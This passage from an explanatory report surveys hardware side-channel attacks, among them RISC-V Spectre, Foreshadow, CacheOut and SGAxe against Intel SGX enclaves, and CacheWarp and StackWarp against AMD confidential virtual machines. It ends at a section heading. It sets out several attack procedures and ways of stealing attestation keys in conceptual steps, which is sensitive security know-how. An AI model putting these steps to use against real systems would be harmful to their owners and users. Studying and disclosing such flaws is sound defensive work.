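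Zenbleed affected only one microarchitecture, AMD's Zen 2. It came from a mistake in how Zen 2 kept track of its registers. Zen 2 has an instruction that clears the upper half of a wide register. If the processor runs this instruction speculatively and then undoes it, the register can end up holding another program's data. An attacker can read that data directly from the register, without timing the cache. AMD corrected the flaw with a microcode update.

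AMD's processors were not affected by Meltdown or MDS, but they were vulnerable to similar attacks. In August 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in some AMD chips that required the same mitigations as MDS, and the Transient Scheduler Attacks of 2025 also exposed old data inside the processor. Someone who switched from Intel to AMD in 2019 to avoid Meltdown and MDS would still have bought a processor with flaws that nobody had found yet.

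Simple in-order cores, such as the Cortex-A53 and the early Atom chips, escaped the original attacks for a different reason. They start instructions in program order, so they seldom get far enough past an unresolved branch to load a secret and then make a second load that depends on it. These cores are slower, and they can have other flaws. According to the summary of *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, a February 2026 talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, even simple in-order RISC-V cores have design flaws and powerful side channels. The sources of leaks included performance counters that any program could read and undocumented instructions that a vendor had added.

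A separate instruction set does not prevent such flaws either. The Chinese company Loongson makes processors with its own instruction set, LoongArch. In August 2026, researchers at the same German centre disclosed LoongLeak, a cache flaw in Loongson's chips that exposes disk encryption keys and password hashes. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reported that software could not fix it, so owners had to turn off simultaneous multithreading or replace the hardware. Loongson has corrected the flaw in its 3A6000 model. Few people outside China use these processors, which limits the damage, but the Chinese government promotes domestic technology and may have many of them in its offices.

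### Spectre on RISC-V processors

The RISC-V instruction set does nothing to prevent Spectre. In 2018, as Lyu and colleagues recall, the RISC-V Foundation stated that no RISC-V chip announced by then was susceptible to Spectre or Meltdown. This may well have been correct, because commercial RISC-V chips were still simple. In 2019, Gonzalez, Korpan and colleagues reproduced Spectre attacks on BOOM, an open-source, out-of-order RISC-V core from the University of California, Berkeley, in *Replicating and Mitigating Spectre Attacks on a Open Source RISC-V Microarchitecture*.

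Evidence from commercial processors came in August 2026 with *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon*, by Gerlach and colleagues. It covers all the out-of-order RISC-V processors on the market, namely the SiFive P550 and the XuanTie C910 and C920. All three were vulnerable to every major form of Spectre, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips*. These attacks exploit wrong predictions for conditional branches, indirect branches and returns, as well as loads that run before an earlier write. On the C910, the researchers read arbitrary Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second, fast enough for an attacker who had found a 4,096-bit encryption key to read it in about a second and a half.

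RISC-V's defences were less advanced than those on x86 and Arm. Its compilers, operating systems and applications had few mitigations because people considered the chips too simple to need them. When a program requests a system call, for example, the Linux kernel uses the call's number as a position in a table. On x86 and Arm, Linux already masked that number after the bounds check to keep speculative execution inside the table. Phoronix's *Linux Lands Safeguard For RISC-V Against Another Microarchitectural Attack Vector* reported that RISC-V got the same protection only in version 6.19.

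Developers cannot copy all the other fixes directly. The RISC-V instruction set has no dedicated speculation barrier, so Gerlach and colleagues had to test which existing instructions stop speculation. According to results that Lyu and colleagues collected as reference answers, reading a performance counter suppresses the leak on the C910, but an instruction that orders only writes does not. The suppression is a side effect of that core's design, and another core can behave differently while fully complying with the instruction set. Until RISC-V has a guaranteed barrier and chips support it, developers have to test each mitigation on each processor.

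The discoverers also searched the Linux kernel for gadgets and submitted patches. By the time the work became public, Linux maintainers had accepted three of the patches and were reviewing others, and SiFive and T-Head had developed mitigations for their own processors.

An open instruction set lets anyone build a compatible core, but the builder may keep the core's design secret, as SiFive does with the P550. T-Head has published the design of the C910, which makes it easier for outsiders to study its predictors and caches, but the C910 was still vulnerable. Publishing a design can help people find a flaw sooner if someone with the right knowledge looks for it.

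The variety of RISC-V cores has a similar trade-off. A mistake like GhostWrite is less likely to reach the whole market if many companies design their own cores. But Spectre affected cores from both SiFive and T-Head anyway, and more designs mean more processors to check the fixes on. A barrier in the instruction set would help by giving software developers one instruction they could rely on, while leaving each designer free to build it differently.

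The amount of testing is a practical problem, and Lyu and colleagues tried to automate some of it. Their system uses several language-model agents to plan experiments, write test programs and interpret the measurements. They wrote 26 questions about properties relevant to Spectre, such as how many return addresses a predictor can hold, and had independent answers to 16 of them for the C910. The system attempted each of those 16 questions five times. It was correct in 81.3% of attempts and answered 15 of the questions correctly at least once. Because nearly one attempt in five was wrong, a person would still have to check a result before basing a mitigation on it.

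### Calculating the effect of a common cause

Anyone who uses processors from several designers needs to know how likely those processors are to fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many devices fail at once because they share a defect.

Suppose that in any year there is a 6% chance that someone finds a serious flaw common to all designs, and a 24% chance for each design that someone finds a serious flaw specific to it. These events are independent, and a design fails if either kind of flaw is found. Both percentages are assumptions for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

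A design survives the year if there is no common flaw (probability 0.94) and it has no flaw of its own (probability 0.76). Three designs all fail if there is a common flaw or if each has a flaw of its own. All three survive only if there is no common flaw and none of them has a flaw of its own.

```
One design fails:        1 − 0.94 × 0.76    = 28.6%
All three fail:          0.06 + 0.94 × 0.24³ = 7.3%
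At least one fails:      1 − 0.94 × 0.76³   = 58.7%
```

The 7.3% figure matters when some devices must keep working. A hospital might run its records system on servers with three different processor designs and be able to move everything to the unaffected ones. It would have no safe servers only if all three designs failed, and using three designs instead of one reduces that probability from 28.6% to 7.3%.

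The 58.7% figure matters when security depends on every device. Suppose a company stores the same secret key on all three kinds of server. An attacker needs to break into only the weakest one to get the key, so using three designs roughly doubles the company's risk. The same applies to a rule that every chip must enforce, such as a limit on who may use the chip, if breaking one design is enough to get around the rule.

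Adding designs widens the gap between the two figures:

| Number of designs | All fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 11.4% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 94.0% |

Adding more designs cannot bring the probability that they all fail below 6%, the probability of the common flaw. Someone who knew only that each design fails with probability 28.6%, and assumed that the designs fail independently, would calculate the probability of all three failing as 0.286³, or 2.3%, which is less than a third of the right answer.

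The probability of failure also depends on how the risk is split between common flaws and flaws particular to one design. Suppose the common flaw had a probability of 15%, and the particular flaws were rarer, so that each design still had a 28.6% probability of failing. All three would then fail with probability 15.3%. The probability of at least one failure would drop to 49.5%, because failures would tend to happen in the same years. Similar designs are therefore bad for someone who needs a working spare, but somewhat better for someone who needs every device to work.

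The model does not account for flaws that affect two designs out of three, which are often found in practice, as Retbleed was, or for the fact that a flaw is not equally useful against every product that has it. It also treats a year as one moment. Three flaws, each particular to one design, may be discovered months apart, with time to repair the first before the second appears, whereas a common flaw affects all three designs on the same day. For someone who needs a working spare, a common flaw therefore matters even more than the 7.3% suggests.

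### Long silence and independent discovery

Processors with many of these flaws were on sale for years before anyone published the flaws. Meltdown became public about 22 years after Intel introduced the P6 design, Downfall eight years after Skylake, and Zenbleed four years after Zen 2. Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, was not surprised that designers had built insecure hardware for 20 years, only that the discovery took so long. In his view, designers rushing to make computers faster did not think about security and lacked the expertise to find such flaws, while the people who had that expertise were busy with ordinary software bugs.

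This is probably right about the shortage of people who knew both fields, but it is too harsh on the designers. They built and tested page permissions and privilege levels. They left out timing, but so did the accepted definition of a correct processor. Secrecy also contributed, because outsiders who might have noticed the problem had to work out the design of caches and predictors by experiment.

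After all those years, several groups found the flaws within months of one another. Three teams discovered Meltdown and two people discovered Spectre, with Horn among the discoverers of both. Randal describes the work at Project Zero as independent of the two academic papers. The timing was probably not a coincidence. Randal notes that the attacks use transient execution to make previously known side channels more severe and easier to exploit, which means that much of the method had already been published. By 2017, researchers knew about Flush+Reload, shared branch predictors and ways of locating the kernel, and anyone who knew this work perhaps needed only one more idea to discover Meltdown.

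The flaws must also have been easier to discover because so many processors shared them. A researcher could test whether a processor would leak kernel memory without rare equipment, because an ordinary laptop was probably vulnerable. This explanation is a reconstruction and does not show how each team came to its idea, but it fits the dates better than the assumption that four separate discoverers got lucky in the same year.

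Known flaws are still being rediscovered, now with automated tools. In 2026, researchers reported what they believed was a new flaw in AMD's processors that let an attacker inject values without using denormals. They had found it with a tool they built to detect transient leaks without access to the chip's design. AMD (2026) replied that the flaw was a variant of Floating Point Value Injection, that the 2021 description had never required denormals, and that the existing guidance still applied.

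Several academic and industrial teams independently found Meltdown within months, so an intelligence agency or a criminal group could have found it earlier and kept it secret. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but the lack of earlier public reports doesn't rule it out. Because most of the world's computers shared the flaw, a secret discoverer would have had a great many targets.

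## Intel SGX: enclaves exposed by speculative execution

Intel introduced SGX (Software Guard Extensions) with its Skylake processors in 2015 to protect data in enclaves even when an attacker controls the operating system. A film distributor, for example, could send a decryption key to an enclave on a customer's PC and expect the customer never to see it. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers repeatedly found new ways to read data inside enclaves. Some also extracted the key a processor uses to prove it is genuine, which let them pass off an ordinary program as an enclave.

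### What SGX promises

An SGX processor sets aside part of main memory for enclaves and encrypts everything in it. It decrypts the data when loading it into its caches, which therefore hold plaintext. If any code outside the enclave, including the kernel, tries to read this memory, the processor returns the dummy value 255 for each byte. It ignores attempts to write.

SGX is designed to protect an enclave even if the operating system, hypervisor and firmware are hostile. The enclave's security is meant to depend only on the processor, its microcode and a few enclaves that Intel wrote and signed. But the operating system still maintains the enclave's page tables, decides when the enclave runs and, because protected memory is scarce, moves encrypted enclave pages out to ordinary memory and back. Several attacks exploited these functions.

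Enclaves can also store data on disk by "sealing" it, which means encrypting it with a key that only the right enclave on the right processor can obtain. During production, Intel burns a random secret into each processor and keeps no record of it. The processor derives sealing keys from this secret and the identity of the enclave or its developer.

### The attestation chain

Before sending its key, the film distributor needs evidence that the program requesting it is the expected enclave on a genuine Intel processor. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues describe the original five-step process in *SoK*, a survey of SGX attacks better known as SGX.Fail.

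1. As the operating system loads the enclave, the processor computes a hash of its initial code and data. This hash is the enclave's measurement, and changing a single instruction would change it.
2. The enclave asks the processor for a report containing the measurement and the developer's identity. The processor signs the report with a key that only Intel's quoting enclave can obtain.
3. The quoting enclave checks the report and turns it into a "quote", which it signs with the machine's private attestation key. The machine received this key from Intel when it first set up SGX.
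4. The distributor forwards the quote to Intel's attestation service, which checks the signature and replies whether the machine has the current security updates.
5. If Intel's reply is satisfactory and the measurement matches the expected one, the distributor sends its decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

The distributor sees only a signature and Intel's assessment of it, not the customer's processor. The attestation key that produces the signature is stored sealed on the customer's disk, and the customer's processor decrypts it whenever the quoting enclave needs it. A customer who can extract the key can run the distributor's enclave as an ordinary program, sign a quote with the measurement the distributor expects, and read whatever the distributor sends. According to van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin in *SGAxe*, only the attestation key distinguishes a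 genuine enclave from a simulator with no protection.

### Foreshadow: reading enclaves through the L1 cache

Meltdown does not work on enclaves because it needs a load that raises an exception, and a forbidden load from enclave memory returns 255 without raising one. In January 2018, two teams separately told Intel about a way around this, and they published it that August as Foreshadow. While investigating their report, Intel found a wider flaw that also exposes kernels and virtual machines, which it named L1 Terminal Fault.

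Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, explain that the processor applies the rule about returning 255 only after the ordinary page-table check has succeeded. The attacker therefore makes that check fail. Suppose the enclave holds a secret byte, again 83:

1. The attacker gets the secret into the L1 cache, for example by letting the enclave run and use it.
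2. The attacker flushes a probe array of 256 pages from the cache, as in Meltdown.
3. The attacker changes the permissions on the enclave's page, which clears the "present" bit in its page-table entry. The entry now tells the processor that the page is not in memory, but it still contains the page's physical address.
4. The attacker's program tries to load the secret byte. The processor will raise an exception because the page is marked absent, so it never reaches the rule about returning 255. In the meantime it takes the physical address from the entry, finds the data in the L1 cache and passes 83 to the next instructions. They load from page 83 of the probe array.
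5. The processor raises the exception and discards the results. The attacker times the 256 pages and finds that page 83 is fast.

Kernel page-table isolation does not help, because the attack depends on a physical address rather than a valid page-table entry. Retpolines and the predictor controls do not help either.

An ordinary user can carry out this basic version. An attacker who controls the operating system can do more by using the instructions that swap enclave pages in and out. When the processor brings a page back, it decrypts all 4,096 bytes into the L1 cache. The attacker can repeat this for every page and read the entire enclave without the enclave running any instructions. The attacker can also read the registers' contents, because the processor saves them in enclave memory whenever it interrupts an enclave.

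Van Bulck and colleagues then attacked Intel's quoting enclave. They read its sealing key, used it to decrypt the stored attestation key, and signed false quotes, which Intel's attestation service accepted. Foreshadow cannot write to enclave memory, but stolen keys also let them decrypt other enclaves' sealed data, change it and reseal it without the enclaves detecting the change.

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues say on the website for their paper *Foreshadow* (2018) that the attack leaves no traces in typical logs, and that an attacker who controls the operating system could alter the logs anyway. Intel therefore had no reliable way to find out which machines' keys attackers had already taken.

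### How one stolen key can endanger other machines

An ordinary signature would let online services recognise a customer's processor and track its owner from one service to another. To prevent this, Intel used a group signature scheme called EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID). Each processor in a group has its own private key, but a single public key verifies signatures from all of them. A signature shows that a processor in the group signed, but not which one.

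EPID's unlinkable mode also protects anyone who steals an attestation key, because nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same processor. Someone who extracts one key can use it for any number of fake enclaves, each of which appears to run on a different genuine machine. According to van Schaik and colleagues in *SGAxe*, an EPID group contains millions of processors. Intel can revoke a key it knows has leaked, but it cannot identify that key from the signatures.

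Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that one leaked key jeopardises the whole SGX ecosystem. This is right for the unlinkable mode, but the SGAxe paper notes that Intel did not recommend that mode by default. In the linkable mode, a service can recognise that a quote comes from a different machine than the one it expects. A company that uses enclaves on its own ten servers would notice a quote from an eleventh machine. The linkable mode gives less protection to a film distributor, which constantly has to accept new machines from the public. The distributor could notice a thousand requests made with the same key, but a thief may need to make only one request.

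### ZombieLoad, CacheOut and SGAxe

Intel released microcode updates against Foreshadow before the attack became public. The updates make the processor flush the L1 cache when it leaves an enclave, but owners also have to turn off simultaneous multithreading (SMT).

ZombieLoad, one of the microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) attacks of May 2019, captured data as an enclave loaded or stored it. A hostile operating system can interrupt an enclave after almost every instruction, so it can sample the processor's internal buffers just as the enclave handles a key. The remedy was again to turn off SMT and clear the buffers.

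CacheOut bypassed this buffer clearing. When the processor evicts modified data from the L1 cache, the data sometimes passes through one of the buffers that Intel's microcode has just cleared. The attacker waits for the clearing, forces the eviction, and samples the buffer. According to *CacheOut*, the attack's website, the attacker can also choose what to leak, which earlier MDS attacks did not allow. Combined with page swapping, CacheOut could read an enclave that was not running.

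SGAxe used CacheOut to steal a machine's attestation key. ZombieLoad's discoverers and others had demonstrated their attacks on quoting enclaves that they had built and signed themselves. Van Schaik and colleagues attacked the quoting enclave that Intel had signed and distributed, on a machine with all of Intel's updates, including those for Foreshadow and ZombieLoad. Intel's software erased the sealing key from memory immediately after using it, so the researchers had only a short time to capture it. With it, they decrypted the attestation key and built a simulator that passed Intel's whole attestation process.

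The attack needed TSX, the transaction feature that also made Meltdown faster. Operating systems had turned TSX off on newer Intel machines, so the researchers turned it back on. SGX's threat model allows this step because it assumes a hostile operating system, so a protection that the operating system can remove does not protect an enclave.

The researchers reported the weakness to Intel in October 2019 and published their first results on 27 January 2020. Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June, which left the weakness public and unfixed for 134 days.

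### Load Value Injection: feeding the enclave false data

Unlike the attacks above, which read data out of the enclave, Load Value Injection (LVI), published in March 2020, feeds the attacker's data into it. In one example, the enclave loads an address from memory and then reads from that address. The attacker fills one of the processor's buffers with the address of a secret and disturbs the enclave's page table so that the first load cannot finish normally. For a moment, the processor gives the enclave the attacker's address instead of the correct one. The enclave then reads its own secret from that address, and if its next load depends on the secret, that load leaves a trace of it in the cache.

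Like Spectre, Load Value Injection (LVI) needs suitable instructions in the enclave. An attacker who finds them can read any part of the enclave's memory, including its keys. Intel's fix required developers to recompile their enclaves with a compiler it supplied, adding an `lfence` barrier after every load that might be vulnerable.

Observers expected a substantial slowdown because a processor can normally have several loads in progress at once, and a barrier after each load forces it to do them one at a time. Four independent loads that each take 200 cycles may all finish after little more than 200 cycles without barriers, but take over 800 with them. Programs load data constantly, so barriers after loads slow them down far more than barriers after a few bounds checks.

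Downfall (2023) leaked data through Intel's gather instruction. A variant called Gather Value Injection fed false values into a victim.

### Restoring trust after a leak

Intel's procedure, trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, repairs the flaw and replaces the keys, because someone may already have copied them. The TCB is everything that has to work correctly for SGX to be secure.

Each microcode update that fixes a serious flaw has a higher security version number. The processor uses this number to derive keys, and it can derive them only for its current version and earlier ones. Suppose Intel fixes a flaw in version 5 by releasing version 6. An updated machine can still open data it sealed under version 5, and it can use its version 6 keys to obtain a new attestation key. A machine still running version 5 can't derive the version 6 keys, and neither can someone who stole its version 5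 keys.

After the recovery date, Intel's attestation service reports machines on the old version as out of date. It has other replies for intermediate cases, including one that means the machine is safe only if the developer has hardened the enclave's own code, as LVI requires. In each case, the service that holds the secrets decides whether to send them anyway.

New keys do not protect secrets the attacker has already read. An enclave that received a password or a film key before the update may have leaked it without anyone noticing, so the enclave's owner has to replace that secret too.

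On machines that use EPID, the microcode update must be part of the firmware and come from the computer or motherboard maker. The processor derives its keys before the operating system starts, so microcode that Windows or Linux loads later can stop the leak but cannot raise the version number, and the machine still fails attestation. On server platforms that use DCAP, a newer form of attestation, Intel has since added a way for the operating system to raise the number.

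### SGX.Fail: how long services stayed exposed

For SGX.Fail, van Schaik and colleagues measured how long manufacturers took to release fixes for SGX flaws. They downloaded every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first to fix a particular flaw on a particular product. The median delay after a flaw became public ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo, and the median manufacturer took 52 days.

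Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out products that never received a fix and measure when an update became available rather than when owners installed it. Many owners never update their firmware, partly because a failed update can damage the motherboard. Microsoft, by comparison, released Windows updates for three of six SGX flaws within a week and took 83 days at most, but those updates could not restore attestation.

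During the delay, a service must either refuse machines without the update and lose customers who have done nothing wrong, or accept them and give its secrets to machines with a known leak. The researchers examined how this worked out in two commercial products.

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, and it relied on SGX to hide the decryption keys. CyberLink could not expect most users to update their firmware, so it accepted machines that Intel reported as out of date. The researchers used Foreshadow on an unpatched Skylake laptop to obtain the laptop's attestation key. They then ran CyberLink's enclave as an ordinary program and signed a false quote for it, and CyberLink's server sent them the disc keys. They used these keys to play an unmodified disc on a Linux machine without SGX.

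Secret Network is a blockchain, a public transaction record kept by many computers, that used enclaves to keep transactions private. Its total market value was about $150 million in October 2022. It did pay attention to Intel's replies, but they were wrong. All its enclaves derived their decryption keys from one shared 32-byte secret, which had never changed since the network launched.

On 9 August 2022, researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposes old data from the processor without speculative execution. Two months later, Intel's service still reported affected machines as trusted. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with a vulnerable Rocket Lake processor and joined the network, which required no deposit for a machine that only checks transactions. They stopped the enclave just after it prepared its encryption key for use. The enclave's cipher, AES, expands a key into related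 round keys, so the researchers could reconstruct the whole key even though the flaw exposed only part of the data. They used it to decrypt the sealed file that held the shared secret.

With that secret, anyone could read every private balance and transfer since the launch. To protect users, the researchers decrypted only their own transactions. Intel had planned to complete its recovery by 7 March 2023, seven months after disclosure. After hearing from the researchers, it brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines, and popular desktops and servers followed in January 2023. Secret Network replaced the shared secret, but its users must assume that everything recorded under the old one is public.

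The design of both services made the damage worse. PowerDVD could have given small groups of customers different keys, so that it could revoke a stolen one with little disruption, and Secret Network could have changed its secret regularly. But even a service that followed all of Intel's advice would still have trusted vulnerable machines for months in 2022.

### Testing Intel's defence

Intel considered side channels outside SGX's threat model. The SGAxe paper quotes Intel as writing that SGX "does not defend against this adversary" and that preventing such attacks "is a matter for the enclave developer".

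It is reasonable to leave defense against one kind of attack to the enclave's developer, who controls the vulnerable code. A hostile operating system can remove an enclave's pages from the page table and see which ones it tries to access, or time its use of the cache. These methods reveal which addresses the enclave loads from and which branches it takes. A developer can write encryption code in which neither depends on the key, though this is much harder for a whole database or web server. Developers can also find and remove Spectre gadgets inside an enclave.

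The argument fails for Foreshadow and CacheOut. They can read an enclave that contains no mistakes and is not even running, so its developer has nothing to correct. Even the quoting enclave, which Intel's own specialists wrote, leaked. Intel's documentation had promised that "enclave memory cannot be read or written from outside the enclave", whatever the attacker's privilege level, and made no exception for reading through the cache. In practice, Intel accepted responsibility for these flaws by issuing microcode for them and replacing the keys.

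A better defence is that the flaws were in particular processors and not in SGX itself. Foreshadow's discoverers agreed, writing that the bug "does not in any way undermine the architectural design of Intel SGX", in a passage quoted by Anjuna, a company that sells software for SGX. Another company could build a processor with the same instructions but without the leak. But some features of the design made the leaks worse. Page swapping let attackers load any enclave page into the cache, and unlinkable signatures let an attacker with one stolen key impersonate many machines.

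Intel could also point out that it patched the flaws and fixed them in later chips. The table lists the eight attacks in SGX.Fail that read data directly from enclaves and shows whether each affected Intel's first SGX design and a much later one.

| Attack | Public | What it exposed | Skylake (2015) | Rocket Lake (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Memory and registers | Yes | No |
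| Leak through the built-in graphics processor | 2019 | First 8 bytes of each cache line, registers | Yes | No |
| MDS, including ZombieLoad | 2019 | Data in transit, vector registers | Yes | No |
| CacheOut | 2020 | Memory and registers | Yes | No |
| CrossTalk | 2020 | Random numbers and sealing keys, from another core | Yes | No |
| MMIO Stale Data | 2022 | Random numbers and sealing keys | Yes | Yes |
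| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Part of memory, registers | No | Yes |
| Downfall | 2023 | Vector registers | Yes | Yes |

Rocket Lake was immune to all five attacks that researchers had published before its release year and vulnerable to all three that came later. Intel had evidently corrected the flaws it knew about, but a buyer in 2021 could not have known that others remained. Intel also eventually stops patching older chips. Skylake desktop chips had reached the end of support when Downfall appeared and received no fix for it.

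### SGX in 2026

Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors in 2021, starting with the 11th and 12th generations of Core, but still offers it on most of its server processors. Schulze, Holz and Freiling (2026), in *CCX*, list Microsoft, IBM, Signal and Mozilla among its users. Signal uses enclaves to find out which of a person's contacts have the app without exposing the contact list to its own servers. Schulze and colleagues consider SGX valuable enough that they built a system to run existing enclaves on Arm processors, although they do not try to eliminate side channels either.

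The film player was one of the SGX products that failed, and its attacker was the machine's owner, the person SGX was supposed to keep out. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, SGX has a poor record because Intel designed it to protect films on single-user home computers, and cloud companies then put it on servers that strangers share. Sharing does create more opportunities for attack, but it doesn't explain the film player's failure.

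AEX-Notify, a feature of newer server processors, lets an enclave run its own code after each interrupt. The enclave can use this to disrupt an attacker who is stepping through it one instruction at a time. This makes many attacks less precise, but it does not stop attacks on an idle enclave, which do not need interrupts.

New flaws of the kind seen since 2018 are still appearing. In August, Intel (2026) released microcode for another load value injection flaw, which its own employees had found. It affects third-generation Xeon Scalable servers and Rocket Lake chips, among others. Intel rated the flaw medium severity and described a risk to kernels and hypervisors, but did not mention enclaves.

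Other weaknesses do not involve speculation. An enclave cannot tell whether other copies of it are running on the same machine, and attestation does not reveal this problem. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examines 72 applications for this weakness. If an enclave allows ten guesses at a password, an attacker who starts a hundred copies might get a thousand guesses. The attacker can also give an enclave an old version of its sealed data, because sealing does not show whether the data is current.

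The root secrets may be at risk too, at least on some cheap older chips. In August 2024, researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted two SGX root keys from an Intel processor. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* considered this harmless because the keys were themselves encrypted and the chips, such as Gemini Lake Refresh, were no longer supported. In March 2026, according to Unmitigated Risk, Ermolov extracted a "global wrapping key" from Gemini Lake by running his own microcode. If that key encrypted the root keys, Mithril's first reason no longer applies. TCB recovery could not help such a chip, because anyone with its root keys could derive the keys for every future version, and no update can change secrets burned into the hardware.

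## Confidential virtual machines and GPUs under attack

To use SGX, a developer has to split a program and decide which part goes into the enclave. With AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, customers can usually move existing software into a confidential virtual machine without rewriting it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the intended roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Nvidia offers similar protection for work on its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models.

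Between 2023 and 2026, researchers found ways around all three systems. Some attacks needed only control of the host's software, and most of these affected AMD. Others used cheap equipment connected to the server's memory and worked against both Intel and AMD.

### From SGX to whole virtual machines

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the stages by which AMD arrived at SEV-SNP. The original SEV encrypted each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. SEV-ES also encrypted the registers whenever the virtual machine stopped running. But the hypervisor still controlled which physical page held which part of the virtual machine's memory, so it could tamper with data it could not read. For example, it could copy the encrypted page that held an account balance of 500, wait until the customer had spent the money, and put the old page back.

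AMD introduced SEV-SNP with its third-generation EPYC server processors (code-named Milan). SEV-SNP added the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every physical page. If the hypervisor tries to write the old balance into one of the virtual machine's pages, the processor checks the table and blocks the write.

AMD and Intel also produce attestations differently. AMD's chips contain a separate Arm core, the AMD Secure Processor, which manages the encryption keys and signs the attestation reports. Intel's TDX still relies on SGX for attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one enclave that Intel wrote and signed, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. Anyone who extracts that enclave's key can forge attestations for both.

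### A GPU's attestation covers only the GPU

Nvidia added confidential computing to its GPUs with the H100. The GPU works together with a confidential virtual machine on the processor beside it:

1. The processor signs an attestation of the virtual machine.
2. Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
3. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, using a key that Nvidia has certified.
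4. The customer checks both statements and then sends the data, which the virtual machine passes to the GPU in encrypted form.

The GPU's report covers only the GPU. The customer needs the processor's attestation to know that the software at the other end of the encrypted connection is the expected virtual machine and not a program that copies everything. If an attacker can forge the processor's attestation, a genuine GPU report may come from a GPU in a different computer.

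The security company Census Labs examined this arrangement on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs, using attestation services from both Intel and Nvidia. The core attestation steps worked as expected, but this tested only normal operation. A forged processor attestation would also look normal to the customer.

### Attacks through the host's software

The hypervisor decides when a confidential virtual machine runs and controls many of the processor's settings. When a program changes a value, the processor often changes only the copy in its cache and updates main memory later. The x86 instruction `INVD` discards the contents of the cache without updating memory. *CacheWarp*, published by Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues in November 2023, showed that a hostile hypervisor could use its control and `INVD` to discard a virtual machine's writes, returning parts of its memory to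 an earlier state.

A login program might start with a result of 0, meaning "allowed", and change it to 1 when the password is wrong. If the change disappears, the program reads the 0 and lets the attacker in. The researchers logged into an OpenSSH server without a password, gained full administrator rights through the `sudo` program, and recovered a complete RSA private key, according to Vumetric's *New CacheWarp AMD CPU attack lets hackers gain root in Linux VMs* (2023). AMD had claimed that SEV-SNP prevented all attacks on integrity. The attacker never had to decrypt the virtual machine's memory, but an attacker logged in as administrator can read it anyway.

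StackWarp, an attack disclosed in January 2026, achieved similar results in a different way. Programs keep temporary values and return addresses in a region of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer holds the address of its top. AMD's processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that helps manage this register. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that a hostile host could use the stack engine to change the stack pointer inside a running confidential virtual machine. A function may then read the wrong value as its return address, so the program continues in the wrong place. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this allowed an attacker to run code of their choice inside the virtual machine.

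The flaw affected every design from Zen 1 to Zen 5. CISPA, where the discoverers work, said that AMD had already released microcode patches. AMD rated its severity at only 4.6 out of 10. Severity scores are lower when an attack requires high privileges, which makes sense for an ordinary server, where an administrator can read everything anyway. But SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from the server's administrator, so the score understates the problem for them.

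Researchers at Google found that AMD's processors did not check microcode signatures properly, a flaw tracked as CVE-2024-56161. Someone with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and change how instructions worked. AMD warned, as quoted by SecurityWeek, that a confidential virtual machine could lose both its confidentiality and its integrity.

AMD released patches in February 2025. It also required new SEV firmware on some machines so that a virtual machine could confirm through its attestation report that the host had the fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* notes that a complete repair needs a BIOS update, which comes from the computer maker. Customers cannot install a BIOS update on a server they rent, so they depend on the attestation report to tell whether the provider has installed it.

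Another flaw was in how SEV-SNP sets up its ownership table, which is in main memory. AMD uses entries in the table to protect the rest of the table. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) call this a catch-22, because the table cannot protect itself before it exists. AMD therefore has the Secure Processor fill it in, but the main cores could still write to part of it during setup. According to The Hacker News (2025), a single 8-byte write let the researchers extract every secret from a confidential virtual machine with a 100% success rate. All processors with SEV-SNP were affected. AMD described only a possible loss of integrity.

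A second weakness in the same setup phase became public in February 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29939* (2026) describes it, in almost the same terms, as a way for a privileged attacker to write to the table during initialization. Two months later, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, an attack on the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack let a malicious host read a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

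| Attack | Public | What the virtual machine lost | AMD designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | November 2023 | Integrity | Up to Zen 3 |
| Microcode signature flaw | February 2025 | Confidentiality and integrity | Zen 1 to Zen 5 |
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Confidentiality and integrity | Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Integrity | Zen 1 to Zen 5 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Confidentiality and trustworthy attestation | Confirmed on Zen 5, with patches for Zen 3 to Zen 5 |

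These attacks all target AMD, but TDX also has side channels. In May 2026, researchers showed that the host of a TDX virtual machine could recover what users typed into a language model. The host needed only one record of the memory locations that the model's software accessed while splitting the text into tokens. It did not have to break the encryption, because the addresses alone revealed the text.

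### Extracting the root seed on EPYC Milan

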